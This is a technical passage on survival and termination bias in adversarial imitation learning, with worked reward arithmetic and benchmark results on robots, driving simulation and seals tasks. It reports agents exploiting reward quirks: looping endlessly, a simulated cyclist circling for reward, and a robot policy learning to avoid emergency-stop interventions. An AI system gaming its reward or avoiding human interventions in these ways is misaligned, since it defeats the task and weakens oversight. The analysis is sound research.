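| 0 | 82,000 |
| 0.25 | 715 |
| 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.693 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 |

The right penalty is ln 2, or 0.693, because the positive reward for each decision is ln 2 when the learner matches the real drivers and D is 1/2 throughout. Subtracting the penalty makes the reward zero everywhere, so the learner gains nothing from a longer or shorter trip. A penalty of 0.6 makes the average trip about 50% longer, and a penalty of 0.9 shortens it by more than a third.

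*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) also warns that adding a constant to every reward can change the best behaviour when episodes vary in length, as trips on the block do.

The value ln 2 also depends on how the program trains its discriminator. If each training batch contains twice as many of the learner's decisions as real ones, and nothing corrects for this, D is 1/3 when the learner matches the real drivers. The positive reward is then 0.405, so the exact penalty is also 0.405. Keeping the penalty at 0.693 would produce trips of about 1.5 links. The log-ratio reward has the same weakness. With this mixture of data it balances at about 1.6 links, because the reward for matching the real drivers is −0.693 per decision instead of zero.

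A fixed penalty can be exact in this example because the right answer is known in advance. A real discriminator is never quite optimal and its average output drifts during training, so the programmer would have to find the penalty by comparing generated trip lengths with real ones.

### A learned reward for having ended

The end-state reward of Kostrikov and colleagues needs no such tuning. Their algorithm, DAC, adds one transition in the absorbing state to every finished trip. The transition that ends the trip and the added one then each occur once per trip, for both real drivers and the learner, so the two transitions have the same D and earn the same reward, r_A.

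Because r_A repeats forever once a trip ends, ending the trip returns r_A/(1−γ), or 20 × r_A. Driving one more link and then ending returns r_go + 19 × r_A. These returns are equal exactly when r_go equals r_A, which requires the discriminator to give continuing and ending the same D. That happens only when the learner, like real drivers, continues twice for every time it ends, which makes the average trip three links.

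This argument does not depend on the discount factor or on which of the three formulas turns D into a reward. It also does not depend on the mixture of real and generated data, because an uneven mixture shifts D in the same way for continuing and for ending.

If trips average six links under the positive reward, ending the trip returns 20.2 and driving one more link first returns 19.8. If they average two, ending returns 11.2 and driving one more link first returns 11.5. In both cases, the policy has a weak incentive to move back toward three links. At three links, ending and continuing both return 13.9, so only the discriminator's response to longer or shorter trips keeps the average there.

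### The right average and the wrong trips

A learner with q = 2/3 has the right average trip length, but its trips still differ from those in the data. A third of them end after one link, and only 4 in 27, about 15%, cover exactly three. In (2/3)⁴ of trips, or 20%, the learner continues four times in a row and returns to a link it has already used, which no real trip does.

A memoryless discriminator cannot correct the error, because the shares of "continue" and "end" are already right. In *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove that for practically any policy that uses its history, there is a memoryless policy that visits each state-action pair just as often. Their opening example has the same structure as the city block, with one state, one action that loops back to it and one that ends the episode. A policy that loops a fixed number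 of times produces episodes of the same length, while the matching memoryless policy produces lengths that follow a geometric distribution, in which short episodes are the most common and very long ones occasionally occur.

For two loops and γ = 0.95, their formula gives the twin a 0.684 probability of continuing, slightly above 2/3 because the formula discounts later visits. The twin's trips average 3.2 links.

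For the same reason, a discriminator's training loss is a poor guide to whether a policy loops. A discriminator that can do no better than guess has a loss of ln 4, about 1.386, when its losses on real and generated decisions are added together. A memoryless discriminator has exactly this loss when q = 2/3, even though 85% of the learner's trips have the wrong length. Choi and colleagues report that TrajGAIL's loss settled near 1.38. Their discriminator receives the whole route so far, so their figure is better evidence that the generated routes resemble real ones.

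In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a robotics benchmark based on a table game in which players strike a ball with a peg, GAIL's discriminator received one frame at a time. Training was numerically stable, but the learner played badly, and the discriminator's average loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.693 of pure guessing. *KlaskTron-IL* proposes giving the discriminator a history of observations as a next step, but does not test this. It also reports that the discriminator's outputs varied little, so a weak reward signal could explain the poor play just as well as the missing history.

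### Where the step count has to go

Now suppose the program adds the number of links driven so far to the state. Only three combinations occur in real trips: continuing at the first link, continuing at the second and ending at the third. If the discriminator receives the count, D for any other combination falls to zero as soon as the learner tries it.

Each expert-like step then earns its reward only once. Under the positive reward, a learner that has matched the real drivers earns 0.693 by ending at the third link. If it drives on, it earns nothing for continuing or for any later link, because no real trip has a fourth link. The count also keeps the negative reward from making trips end early, because completing a real trip returns −1.98, while stopping at the first link returns −18.4 if the program keeps D above 10⁻⁸.

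Giving the count to the policy alone does not shorten the average trip, because every lap still earns the same rewards. When D is 1/2 throughout, ending at the third link returns 0.69 and driving one more link first returns 1.35. The balance point still requires one ending per 82,000 decisions, though the learner could space its endings differently, perhaps by making every trip exactly 82,000 links long.

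Giving the count only to the discriminator also fails. Continuing earns a reward at the first two links and zero after that, but the policy doesn't have the count, so it must use the same q at every link. Differentiating the expected return with respect to q shows that it increases with q at every value of q. The learner therefore drifts towards circling forever, although almost all of its driving earns nothing, because the positive reward never penalises an unrealistic step. The log-ratio reward would at least penalise the extra links.

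| Count given to | Outcome under the positive reward |
|---|---|
| Neither | Trips average 82,000 links |
| Policy only | Trips average 82,000 links |
| Discriminator only | Trips grow without limit |
| Both | Every trip covers three links |

The value estimator also needs the count. For a learner that matches the real drivers, the remaining return is 1.98 at the first link, 1.35 at the second and 0.69 at the third. Without the count, the estimator can only learn the average, 1.34. Driving on from the third link then appears to be worth 0.95 × 1.34 = 1.27, more than the 0.69 for ending, even though the discriminator gives no reward for driving on. The estimate would improve only after enough overlong trips had lowered the average.

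There is only one way round this block, so a visit history contains the same information as the count. A discriminator that receives only the current and previous links can recognise the first decision of a trip but cannot distinguish the second from the fifth. With that input, the average trip falls from 82,000 links to about 950, which is still more than 200 laps. A window of three links works, but only by a small margin. Ending at the third link earns 0.69, and ending after a detour earns the same amount later, discounted by 5% per link.

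Longer windows have had mixed results on robots. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022) compared discriminators that received two, four or eight steps. On a standing-up task, longer windows tended to speed up learning and slightly improve the final score. When a person had made the demonstrations by moving the robot by hand, longer windows brought no clear benefit, and sometimes the robot failed to learn a motion it had learned with a shorter one. The researchers lengthened the window to stop the learner from copying only part of a motion, not to prevent loops, so the results are mainly evidence about how hard such discriminators are to train.

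### Tests with agents that know the time

The best evidence for adding a counter to the policy comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. Pardo and colleagues gave agents the remaining time as an extra number, scaled from −1 to 1, and compared them with agents that lacked it on 19 simulated control tasks, using ten random seeds per task. Most tasks had a limit of 1,000 steps. The extra number significantly improved scores and stability, especially when future rewards were not discounted, where agents without it often failed badly. On the hopping task, one of those agents learned to stand in place and collect the bonus for staying upright.

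Pardo and colleagues attribute the difference to state aliasing, where situations with different futures look identical to the agent. They demonstrate it in a small grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20, where each move carries a penalty of 1 and time runs out after three steps. An agent that could not see the remaining time walked towards the nearest goal even when it could not arrive in time, because the high values of squares near the goal had raised the estimates for squares too far away. An agent that could see the remaining time stayed where it was and avoided the penalty. The value estimate of 1.34 on the city block is wrong for the same reason.

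If the time limit never changes, the number of steps taken so far works as well as the time remaining, and an agent can count those steps itself. Recurrent networks may partly make up for not being given the time, but supplying it directly is simpler. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found a related result in language models: agents told the remaining time before every turn had an advantage over agents told only the total at the start.

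These experiments support giving the count to the policy and the value estimator, but they don't test giving it to a discriminator, because none of the agents learned from one. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018) come closer to that test in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*. They trained a simulated human figure to copy recorded movements and compared discriminators with and without a phase, a number that runs from 0 at the start of the movement to 1 at its end. The versions without the phase did worst overall. All versions managed simple skills such as running, and the differences appeared on harder ones such as a dance and a backflip.

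Peng and colleagues measured errors in joint angles, not loops, so their result shows that a discriminator can make good use of progress through a task, but not that this prevents circling. A phase can also differ from a step count. If it reset to 0 at the start of each lap, a vehicle's tenth lap of the block would look the same as its first.

### When real trips differ in length

The step count works perfectly on the block because every real trip has the same length. When real trips differ in length, memory leaves some survival bias, as it does in TrajGAIL, though the bias on this block is moderate. Suppose half of real trips cover two links and half cover four, so the average is still three. Under the positive reward, a learner with full memory chooses the longer trip 84% of the time instead of 50%, and its trips average 3.7 links. With the log-ratio reward or a learned end-state reward,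 it chooses the longer trip 50% of the time.

Another option is to score only complete trips. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, did this in BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows written instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key". Their discriminator is a recurrent network that scores the whole episode, and the agent receives a single positive reward at the end. They chose this design partly to avoid survival bias. The agent ends an episode with a "Done" action, which they also added to the end of every demonstration.

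On the block with trips of two or four links, a single reward at the end would reverse the bias and make it much smaller. The learner would choose the longer trip about 46% of the time, because discounting over the two extra steps reduces its reward by about 10%.

Żołna and colleagues found that discriminators trained only on complete episodes gave success rates of 98.7%, 98.2% and 94.9% on three tasks, compared with 93.6%, 95.3% and 85.0% when training also included unfinished episodes. This favours judging whole episodes, but they suspect that the unfinished episodes lowered success because the first part of an expert's episode is hard to tell apart from a failed attempt by the learner, rather than because of survival bias.

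In a separate test of the paper's improved method, the agent could not end an episode with the "Done" action. Success on the same three tasks fell from over 99% to 64%, 47% and 16%. The paper attributes part of the benefit of "Done" to shorter episodes, which let the agent practise more often in the same number of steps.

In some tasks, a policy needs to know more about the past than the step number. Suppose a driver makes two journeys a day and takes either the motorway both times or side streets both times, with equal probability. A policy that knows only which journey it is on can match the average by choosing the motorway half the time on each, but it will mix the two routes on half of all days. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, prove that such mismatches can be large even in three-step tasks. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and a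 policy may depend only on the state and the step number, there are tasks in which the distribution of total rewards under any such policy differs from the expert's by at least 0.5 on average.

Their remedy adds the reward collected so far to the state, rounded to a grid to keep the number of possible totals manageable. A finer grid reduces the error but takes more memory. Their two main algorithms need the expert's true reward, which recorded vehicle trips don't include.

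## Robot manipulation and simulated driving: shifting the reward down or up

In the city block example, subtracting exactly ln 2 from the reward at each step cancelled the survival bias. Nobody can calculate that number in advance for a real robot or a simulated street. In two recent systems, the choice of constant depends on what the end of an episode means. The robot arm's episodes end in success, so its designers shift the reward down until it is negative at every step. In the driving simulation, where episodes end early only in failure, the designers shift the reward up until it is positive on average.

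### A reward made from a cloned policy

Scherer and colleagues, in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, fine-tune pi-0.5, a large neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They use no discriminator. Their reward comes from coherent imitation learning, which Watson, Huang and Heess introduced in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023). The method first trains a policy π by behavioural cloning and then defines the reward as

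r(s, a) = α [ln π(a|s) − ln p(a|s)],

where p is a uniform distribution over all possible actions and α sets the scale. An action earns a positive reward if the clone considers it likelier than chance.

Suppose an action is a single number between −1 and 1, so that p has a density of 0.5 everywhere, and set α to 1. If the clone gives the expert's usual action a density of 5, that action gets a reward of ln(5/0.5), or about 2.30. An action with a density of 0.05 gets about −2.30. Watson and colleagues designed the clone's network to fall back towards the uniform distribution in states unlike any demonstration, so every action there gets a reward of about zero.

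The method is called coherent because, in theory, the cloned policy is already the best policy under this reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore start from the clone and improve it. When the reward or the value estimate starts from scratch, early training often destroys what the policy learned from cloning.

The formula for coherent rewards makes them positive on average. In the theory, the policy also receives a penalty of α [ln π(a|s) − ln p(a|s)] for being less random than p. For a policy that matches the clone, this penalty exactly cancels the reward, so the policy gains nothing from a longer or shorter episode. In practice, Watson and colleagues found that this penalty made training diverge, and they replaced it with a penalty for departing from the clone. A policy that matches the clone now receives no penalty and keeps the whole reward, which in any state averages α times the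 Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and p, a measure of difference that is never negative.

That suits a walking robot, but Watson and colleagues found it unsuitable for tasks that end on success. A robot that hovered above the table indefinitely, receiving a reward of 2.30 for each action, would have a return of 230 at γ = 0.99. This gives it the incentive to "stay alive" that Scherer and colleagues warn about.

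### Subtracting the maximum

The remedy in both papers is to find the highest reward that any step can earn and subtract it from every step. The clone's output is roughly a bell curve, whose peak gets higher as the curve gets narrower. Watson and colleagues therefore set a minimum variance, σ²_min, which caps the reward at

−½ ln(πσ²_min/2) + c̃.

Here π is the number 3.14…, and c̃ is a constant that depends on how the program squeezes actions into their permitted range. Scherer and colleagues replace this bound with the highest reward in the demonstrations and clip any reward that is still above zero.

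In the one-number example, a minimum standard deviation of 0.05 gives a maximum of 2.77, ignoring c̃. After the shift, the reward is −0.47 for the expert's usual action, −2.77 for an unfamiliar state and −5.07 for the unlikely action. Hovering forever now has a return of −47, so finishing is better. The shift preserves the gaps between actions, but unfamiliar states no longer have a reward of zero.

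To test how much of a task a policy can learn from the reward's sign alone, Watson and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a constant. A reward of +1 per step was enough for Hopper, a one-legged robot, but not for a two-legged one. A reward of −1 per step worked for lifting an object but not for fitting a square nut onto a peg. The shifted coherent reward roughly matched or beat the constant on the manipulation tasks, especially with few demonstrations. Watson and colleagues kept the unshifted reward for locomotion, so they chose the sign by hand for each kind of task.

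### Six tasks for a large robot policy

Retraining all of pi-0.5 by reinforcement learning would take too much computation, so Scherer and colleagues freeze it and train a small policy alongside it. Pi-0.5 outputs ten actions at a time, the small policy outputs one at every step, and the robot carries out the average of their actions. Each of the six simulated tasks has 200 demonstrations, and an episode enters the absorbing state when the robot succeeds.

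The table gives median success rates over five random seeds. The fourth column offers the closest comparison for judging what the learned reward adds. The method there uses the same kind of small policy with the same cloning and starting data, but replaces the learned reward with the task's own feedback and drops the penalty for departing from the clone. The last column shows ResFit, an earlier fine-tuning method that also uses the task's feedback. Scherer and colleagues specify this feedback as −1 per step on every task except Square.

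| Task | pi-0.5 alone | Learned reward | Task feedback, same small policy | Task feedback, ResFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84% | 96% | 82% | 96% |
| Coffee | 78% | 98% | 5% | 100% |
| Mug Cleanup | 68% | 80% | 10% | 94% |
| Threading | 14% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Nut Assembly | 22% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Hammer Cleanup | 98% | 100% | 12% | 98% |

Threading, a precise insertion task, shows the largest gain. Before fine-tuning, pi-0.5 approached the hole along widely varying paths, and fine-tuning taught the robot to line up first. Extra demonstrations did not have this effect. A version of pi-0.5 trained on 2,000 of them succeeded only 2% of the time. The abstract counts five tasks at 90% or above, but these figures give four. On a real arm pushing a cube along a track, the method was nearly perfect after about 28 minutes of practice.

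The negative sign cannot explain the result on Threading, because the two methods that failed there also had a reward of −1 per step. ResFit matched or nearly matched the learned reward on four tasks, which suggests that a plain step penalty is often enough when the robot already succeeds most of the time. ResFit failed on Threading overall, but its upper quartile was 96%, so some runs did learn the task.

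Scherer and colleagues did not test the shift on its own, which would require a run with the original positive reward and everything else unchanged. Watson and colleagues report that the unshifted reward was poorly suited to such tasks, but they give no success rates for it. The case for the shift therefore rests mainly on a strong arithmetic argument and that brief report.

### An offset that keeps simulated cars on the road

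Konstantinidis and colleagues, in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, train one policy to control all the cars and pedestrians in a traffic scene. A scene lasts ten seconds, or 50 steps, but a vehicle's episode ends early if it collides or leaves the road. They use the log-ratio reward, which is negative on average while the discriminator can distinguish the policy's behavior from the demonstrations, so cars learn to end their episodes quickly.

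In earlier work the same group added a constant of 5 to every reward. The effect of a fixed constant depends on how good the discriminator is. If the average reward is −4, adding 5 leaves +1 per step, and at the paper's discount factor of 0.95, driving forever is worth 20. If a better discriminator lowers the average to −6, adding 5 leaves −1 per step. Driving forever is then worth −20, so crashing early is again the better choice. A researcher comparing two discriminators this way would partly be comparing their incentives to survive.

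The new offset is recalculated in every training round, n:

c(n) = r_target − r_mean(n),

where r_mean(n) is the average reward of the learner's steps in that round and r_target is a number that the researchers choose. With a target of 9, the offset is 13 when the average is −4 and 15 when it is −6, so an average step always earns 9. The offset does not fade as the learner improves. When the learner matches real traffic, the log-ratio reward averages zero and the offset equals the whole target.

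Konstantinidis and colleagues tested the offset by training their older driving model with both versions, using seven random seeds. Position error is the distance between a simulated road user and the real one after ten seconds. The last two rows show models trained on the DeepScenario recordings and then run in the INTERACTION scenes.

| Test | Offset | Position error | Collisions between vehicles |
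|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScenario | fixed, 5 | 7.86 m | 1.09% |
| DeepScenario | adaptive | 7.79 m | 0.67% |
| INTERACTION | fixed, 5 | 8.51 m | 1.38% |
| INTERACTION | adaptive | 9.05 m | 0.70% |
| Trained on one, tested on the other | fixed, 5 | 16.05 m | 5.54% |
| Trained on one, tested on the other | adaptive | 14.44 m | 3.24% |

Collisions fell in all three tests, while position error rose in one of them. However, the adaptive and fixed offsets differed in size as well as in how they were set. The researchers chose targets of 9 for DeepScenario and 33 for INTERACTION after trying many values, but kept the fixed offset at 5. A larger fixed offset might have prevented as many collisions. There is a stronger case for adapting the offset to make experiments comparable than to make cars safer.

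### A bicycle that circled for its reward

Konstantinidis and colleagues write that the earlier fixed offset encourages survival "without altering the policy's optimal behavior" with respect to the discriminator, and they describe the adaptive version as reward shaping. A 1999 theorem can be used to check whether an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

The problem was already familiar by then. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, earning the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

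Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce this to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each move has a reward of −1, except the last move, into the goal, which has a reward of 100. If every move towards the goal earns an extra 3, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so going back and forth gains 1 each time. Without discounting, a cyclist who repeats this for long enough collects more than the 100 for arriving.

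Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to give such hints safely. Assign every state a number, its potential Φ(s), for instance an estimate of how close it is to the goal. Then add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The best policy with this addition is also the best policy without it, whatever potential the designer picks. If Klassen's four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still gains 3, but a move back now loses 3. Going back and forth costs 2, exactly as it did before anyone added a hint.

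The reason is that the additions cancel along the way. Over T steps from s₀ to s_T, they sum to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each state in between contributes its potential once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The second term is the same for every policy that starts at s₀. The first shrinks to nothing if the episode never ends. If the episode does end and the program stops adding rewards there, the final state needs a potential of zero, or else the choice of where and when to stop affects the total. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: an added reward of any other form can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the task.

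### When a constant is harmless

In a task that never ends, a constant c can be written as a difference of potentials. If every state has the potential Φ = −c/(1−γ), then γΦ − Φ equals c on every step, so the theorem applies. This agrees with the direct calculation for GAIL's endless episodes.

Adding a constant c to the reward is also harmless when every episode lasts exactly T steps, because every policy's return then rises by the same amount, c(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ). If a simulated car that crashed stayed in its scene and kept collecting rewards for all 50 steps, an offset of 5 would add 92.3 to the return of every policy, so it would favor neither reckless nor careful driving.

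The guarantee fails when the learner's actions determine how long the episode lasts. With an offset of 5, a car that crashes on its first step gains 5, one that lasts ten steps gains 40.1, and one that reaches the time limit gains 92.3. The theorem also gives the correction. A crash leads to a final state with a potential of zero, so the amount added to the reward on the last step would have to be c/(1−γ), or 100, instead of 5. Every car would then gain 100 in total no matter when it crashed, and the offset would no longer discourage crashing.

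### Does the driving offset change the best policy?

The claim holds in the ideal case where real drivers never crash and the learner can copy them exactly. The learner then reaches the end of every scene with D = 0.5 throughout, and any unrealistic action earns less, so adding a positive constant gives it no reason to change. Real traffic comes close to the first condition, since only 0.16% of the recorded vehicles in the DeepScenario data are marked as colliding with another vehicle.

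The second condition is much harder to meet, and the claim fails without it. Suppose a car can enter a junction in two ways. It can copy the human manoeuvre, and its copy looks realistic (D = 0.5) but is slightly inaccurate and has a 1% chance of ending in a collision. It can also brake in a way that real drivers seldom do, which has D = 0.1 and no risk of collision. The car drives realistically after either choice.

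Without an offset, the human manoeuvre is better because it earns 0 and braking earns −2.197. With an offset of c, surviving the step is worth 0.95 × 20c, or 19c, if the program calculates value as though the scene continued. A 1% chance of losing this reduces the expected return by 0.19c, so braking becomes better once c exceeds about 11.6. The car would still drive like a human at the DeepScenario target of 9, but would brake at the INTERACTION target of 33.

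The researchers' own ablation supports the same conclusion. They trained models with targets from 1 to 39, in steps of 2, with five random seeds for each. Raising the target generally reduced failures, especially at low targets. Position error also fell at first, because cars that stay on the road can follow real traffic for longer, but then it rose again. On DeepScenario, the rise began at a target of about 9. Konstantinidis and colleagues interpret this as a shift from realism towards robustness. The ablation does not prove that the best policy changed, because an offset that left it unchanged could still affect how well training went. Together with the junction example, though, the ablation makes the general claim hard to defend.

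Scherer and colleagues also cite the theorem. They show that the coherent reward is the expert's unknown true reward plus a difference of potentials, and conclude that both have the same best policy. This does not hold for the shifted reward, because success ends the episode. In the one-number example at γ = 0.99, suppose the expert's route to the goal takes 20 more steps, each worth −0.47 after the shift, for a return of −8.5. A shortcut through unfamiliar states at −2.77 per step has a higher return if it takes at most three steps, although its reward would be zero without the shift.

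For these manipulation tasks the change is mild and mostly useful, because the robot still succeeds, only sooner. It would be dangerous if the episode could also end in failure. If breaking the mug also ended the episode, and the clone gave dropping it a density of 0.05, dropping it immediately would return −5.07, which is better than the −8.5 for carrying it to the table.

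## A large comparison of methods, and the case for fixed-length episodes

Watson and colleagues chose the sign or offset of the reward by hand, as did Konstantinidis and colleagues. This is reasonable when the goal is a working robot or simulation, but it complicates comparisons between imitation methods because the right sign can raise a score by itself. A team at Google Research trained more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* and measured the size of this effect.

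### How the Google team compared half a million agents

The team wrote one program with more than 50 adjustable settings, including the reward formula, the reinforcement learning algorithm, the size of each network and whether to use DAC's absorbing state. They ran it on ten tasks. Five were the usual simulated walkers and runners, and the other five used a simulated five-fingered hand that aligns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The door and hammer tasks each count twice, once with demonstrations from a trained program and once with recordings of people. Every task had 11 demonstrations, keeping only every twentieth step.

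The team drew each setting at random, independently of the others, and trained an agent with each resulting combination. The first experiment used 12,083 combinations per task. After dropping the clearly poor options, the team ran the main experiment with 25,334 per task. A third experiment, on how much computation training needed, used 7,991. Each agent's score was the average of ten tests taken over the course of its training, so agents that learned quickly scored higher. The scale runs from 0 for random actions to 1 for the demonstrator.

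Most random combinations work badly. On Humanoid, 90% of the agents in the main experiment finished at 0.51 or lower. An average over all agents would mostly reflect these failures, so for each option the team reports the 95th percentile of the agents that used it. A researcher who tried 13 random combinations would have about an even chance of reaching that level, since 0.95¹³ is roughly 0.5. But identifying the best of the 13 requires the task's true score, which researchers don't have in a real imitation problem.

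### The positive reward loses its lead

In five of the ten tasks (Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid and the pen task), the episode ends early if the robot falls or the hand drops the pen, so longer episodes go with better behaviour. Without the absorbing state, the positive reward did much better than the others on these tasks, but adding the state removed its advantage. The team concludes that much of the learning had come from reward bias rather than imitation of the expert.

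This is stronger evidence than the Kuka arm results, where the reward formula and the treatment of the end state may have changed together. Here the team varied the two independently, and the random draws balanced out everything else. With the absorbing state on, the log-ratio reward did best on every task with program-generated demonstrations, the negative reward was only slightly worse, and the positive reward fell short on Humanoid and the pen.

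The study provides little evidence about looping, though, because none of its ten tasks lets the learner end an episode by succeeding. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, and the door and hammer episodes always last 200 steps. The results show that survival bias inflates scores on tasks where the goal is to survive, but they don't show how much it hurts performance on tasks where the goal is to finish.

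The first experiment also included a fourth formula, FAIRL, which equals −h·eʰ, where h is the log-ratio reward. It gives 0.24 at D = 0.1, zero at D = 0.5 and −19.8 at D = 0.9, so it slightly rewards steps unlike the expert's and heavily penalises steps that resemble the expert's. In theory it still matches the expert's behaviour when all episodes have the same length, but it performed much worse than the other three formulas. The team dropped it and suspected that its very large values were the cause.

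### Human demonstrators decide when to stop

The ranking changed when the demonstrations came from people. The positive reward did best on the human versions of the door and hammer tasks, even with the absorbing state enabled.

The team attributes this to how episodes end. The people who recorded the demonstrations decided when the task was done, and the recording ended there, but the agent must always act for 200 steps. If a person opens the door in 120 steps, the recording doesn't show what to do in the other 80. Some recordings also run past 200 steps, which the agent cannot match. It may therefore be impossible for the agent to copy the human data exactly.

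The reward formulas differ in how they penalize a mismatch that the learner can't avoid. Under an ideal discriminator, the positive reward corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which never exceeds ln 2. The log-ratio reward corresponds to a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if the learner visits even one state that the expert never visits. The team suspects that the bounded penalty works better when some mismatch is unavoidable.

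That sounds plausible, but it rests on only two tasks, and the scores may be a poor guide. The best agent trained on human hammering demonstrations finished at 5.55, where 1 is the human score. An agent that far above its demonstrators is not copying them closely, so a formula could score higher by tolerating more departure from the demonstrations. The results do support the team's conclusion that program-generated demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones.

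None of this has settled which formula to use. The 2025 survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* still presents the positive reward as GAIL's standard form.

### The ending as a leak

The Google team treats the absorbing state as the solution to variable-length episodes. The maintainers of the open-source library imitation disagree. They argue in their documentation that the ending reveals the task whatever reward the program assigns to it, and they call this an information leak. In pole-balancing, for example, someone chose to end the episode when the pole falls, and that choice already contains most of what the learner should be getting from the demonstrations.

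An answer in the online thread *why could there be information leak if we do not use fixed horizons* uses the same example. A program that gives a positive reward for every action, regardless of what the expert did, will train a policy that keeps the pole up. The only information it needs is the sign of the reward, which is one bit. The maintainers warn that differences between algorithms, or between two versions of one algorithm, may therefore be illusory. They cite Kostrikov and colleagues, who trained a hopping robot without demonstrations.

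In their view, a learned end-state reward corrects the bias but leaves the leak in place, so every algorithm can exploit it equally well. With the same hopping robot, for example, demonstrations that run to the time limit never enter the absorbing state, while every fall does, so DAC's indicator alone can separate falls from expert behaviour. Without that indicator, the discriminator would have to learn to tell a fallen robot from the expert by joint angles and heights.

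In *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, Dsouza (2022) tested how far a learner could get on the leak alone. He removed the expert's half of the discriminator's training loss, so that the program never used the demonstrations, and kept the negative reward. In several grid and 3D maze tasks with image inputs, where episodes could end early only in success, this version learned quickly while the ordinary method failed. In a task where lava also ended the episode, it learned nothing, because the learner could end an episode quickly without reaching the goal.

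Dsouza also tried several constant rewards, which should have worked just as well if only the sign of the reward mattered, but they didn't. A possible reason, which the post does not test, is that the crippled discriminator's output was not quite constant. Training it only on the learner's states would lower D fastest in the states visited most, which would reward exploration. The experiments therefore show that a program can solve the mazes without demonstrations, but perhaps not from the sign of the reward alone.

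*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) demonstrates this more cleanly, with robots that learn while an expert supervises and can press an emergency stop. The researchers fine-tuned an existing policy and fixed the learned part of the reward at zero, so the interventions supplied no reward signal. But each stop still ended the episode and cut off everything the robot could have earned afterwards. The policy learned to avoid interventions above all else, drifted away from the behaviour it was supposed to keep, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers fixed this by treating the stop as a truncation instead of a true ending.

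Learning from episode endings can also be legitimate. *Arrive and Survive* deliberately trains robots this way, using only a one-bit signal that an episode ended in failure. A real robot can usually detect that it has fallen, and there is no reason to withhold this information from a learner that will be deployed. The information leaked by episode endings matters most when a researcher wants to attribute a score to the demonstrations.

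### What the library refuses, and what it allows

By default, the imitation library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL or AIRL on a task with variable-length episodes. The same check applies to an algorithm that learns a reward from people's preferences between short clips of behaviour. It does not apply to behavioural cloning or DAgger, a method in which an expert gives corrections during training, because both learn from single steps and cannot exploit episode length.

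Users can switch the check off, and the maintainers list three situations in which that may be appropriate:

- studying the bias itself, for example by comparing variable and fixed lengths
- automated tests that the code still runs on such tasks
- tasks where the rule for ending is trivial but the behaviour is hard, such as a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube, provided the researcher discloses the leak prominently

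They do not otherwise support such training, and say they won't tune their algorithms for it because the gains "would not represent real progress".

### Fixed-length tasks in seals

For everyone else, the maintainers point to a sister project, seals (Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications). Part of it consists of standard tasks with side channels removed, including episode boundaries and scores that appear in the learner's observations. In Ant, Hopper and Walker, seals switches off early termination, so a robot that falls stays on the floor until time runs out. Episodes then all have the same length, so a constant reward no longer favours any policy.

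Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) benchmarked the *imitation* library on these versions with five random seeds per task. The table rescales their average returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

| Task | Originally ends after a fall | GAIL | AIRL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | yes | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| Hopper | yes | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Walker | yes | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
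| HalfCheetah | no | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Swimmer | no | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

GAIL does nearly as well as the expert even though episode length can't help it here. It can evidently imitate without survival bias, though that bias may have inflated its scores in earlier comparisons. AIRL's results are harder to interpret. On Hopper, where Wang's runs with the log-ratio reward had scored zero, it now matches the expert, as one would expect if early endings had been the problem. On Ant it is still close to random, and termination bias can't be the reason because these episodes cannot end early. Gleave and colleagues note that the original AIRL experiments used a customised Ant, so the algorithm may not suit the standard one.

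### What DERAIL's early-termination tasks measure

The rest of seals consists of small diagnostic tasks from *DERAIL*, including the adapted three-state problem in which two of three GAIL implementations prolonged their episodes. The problem has two versions, listed in seals' *Diagnostic Tasks* as EarlyTermPos and EarlyTermNeg, and their true scores have opposite signs. A method that ignores its demonstrations can therefore pass one version but not both. The three projects share several authors, so their agreement on fixed lengths is not independent support.

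The published chart understates how badly the looping implementations did, because *DERAIL* cuts the scale off at −1 to keep it comparable with the other tasks. Under the task's specification, a random policy lasts 3.9 steps on average, the expert in the negative version stops after two, and a policy that always steps back runs to the ten-step limit. With random play at 0 and the expert at 1, constant looping scores about −3.3. One of the two looping implementations was the GAIL in the imitation library, so the library's rule guards against a fault in its own code.

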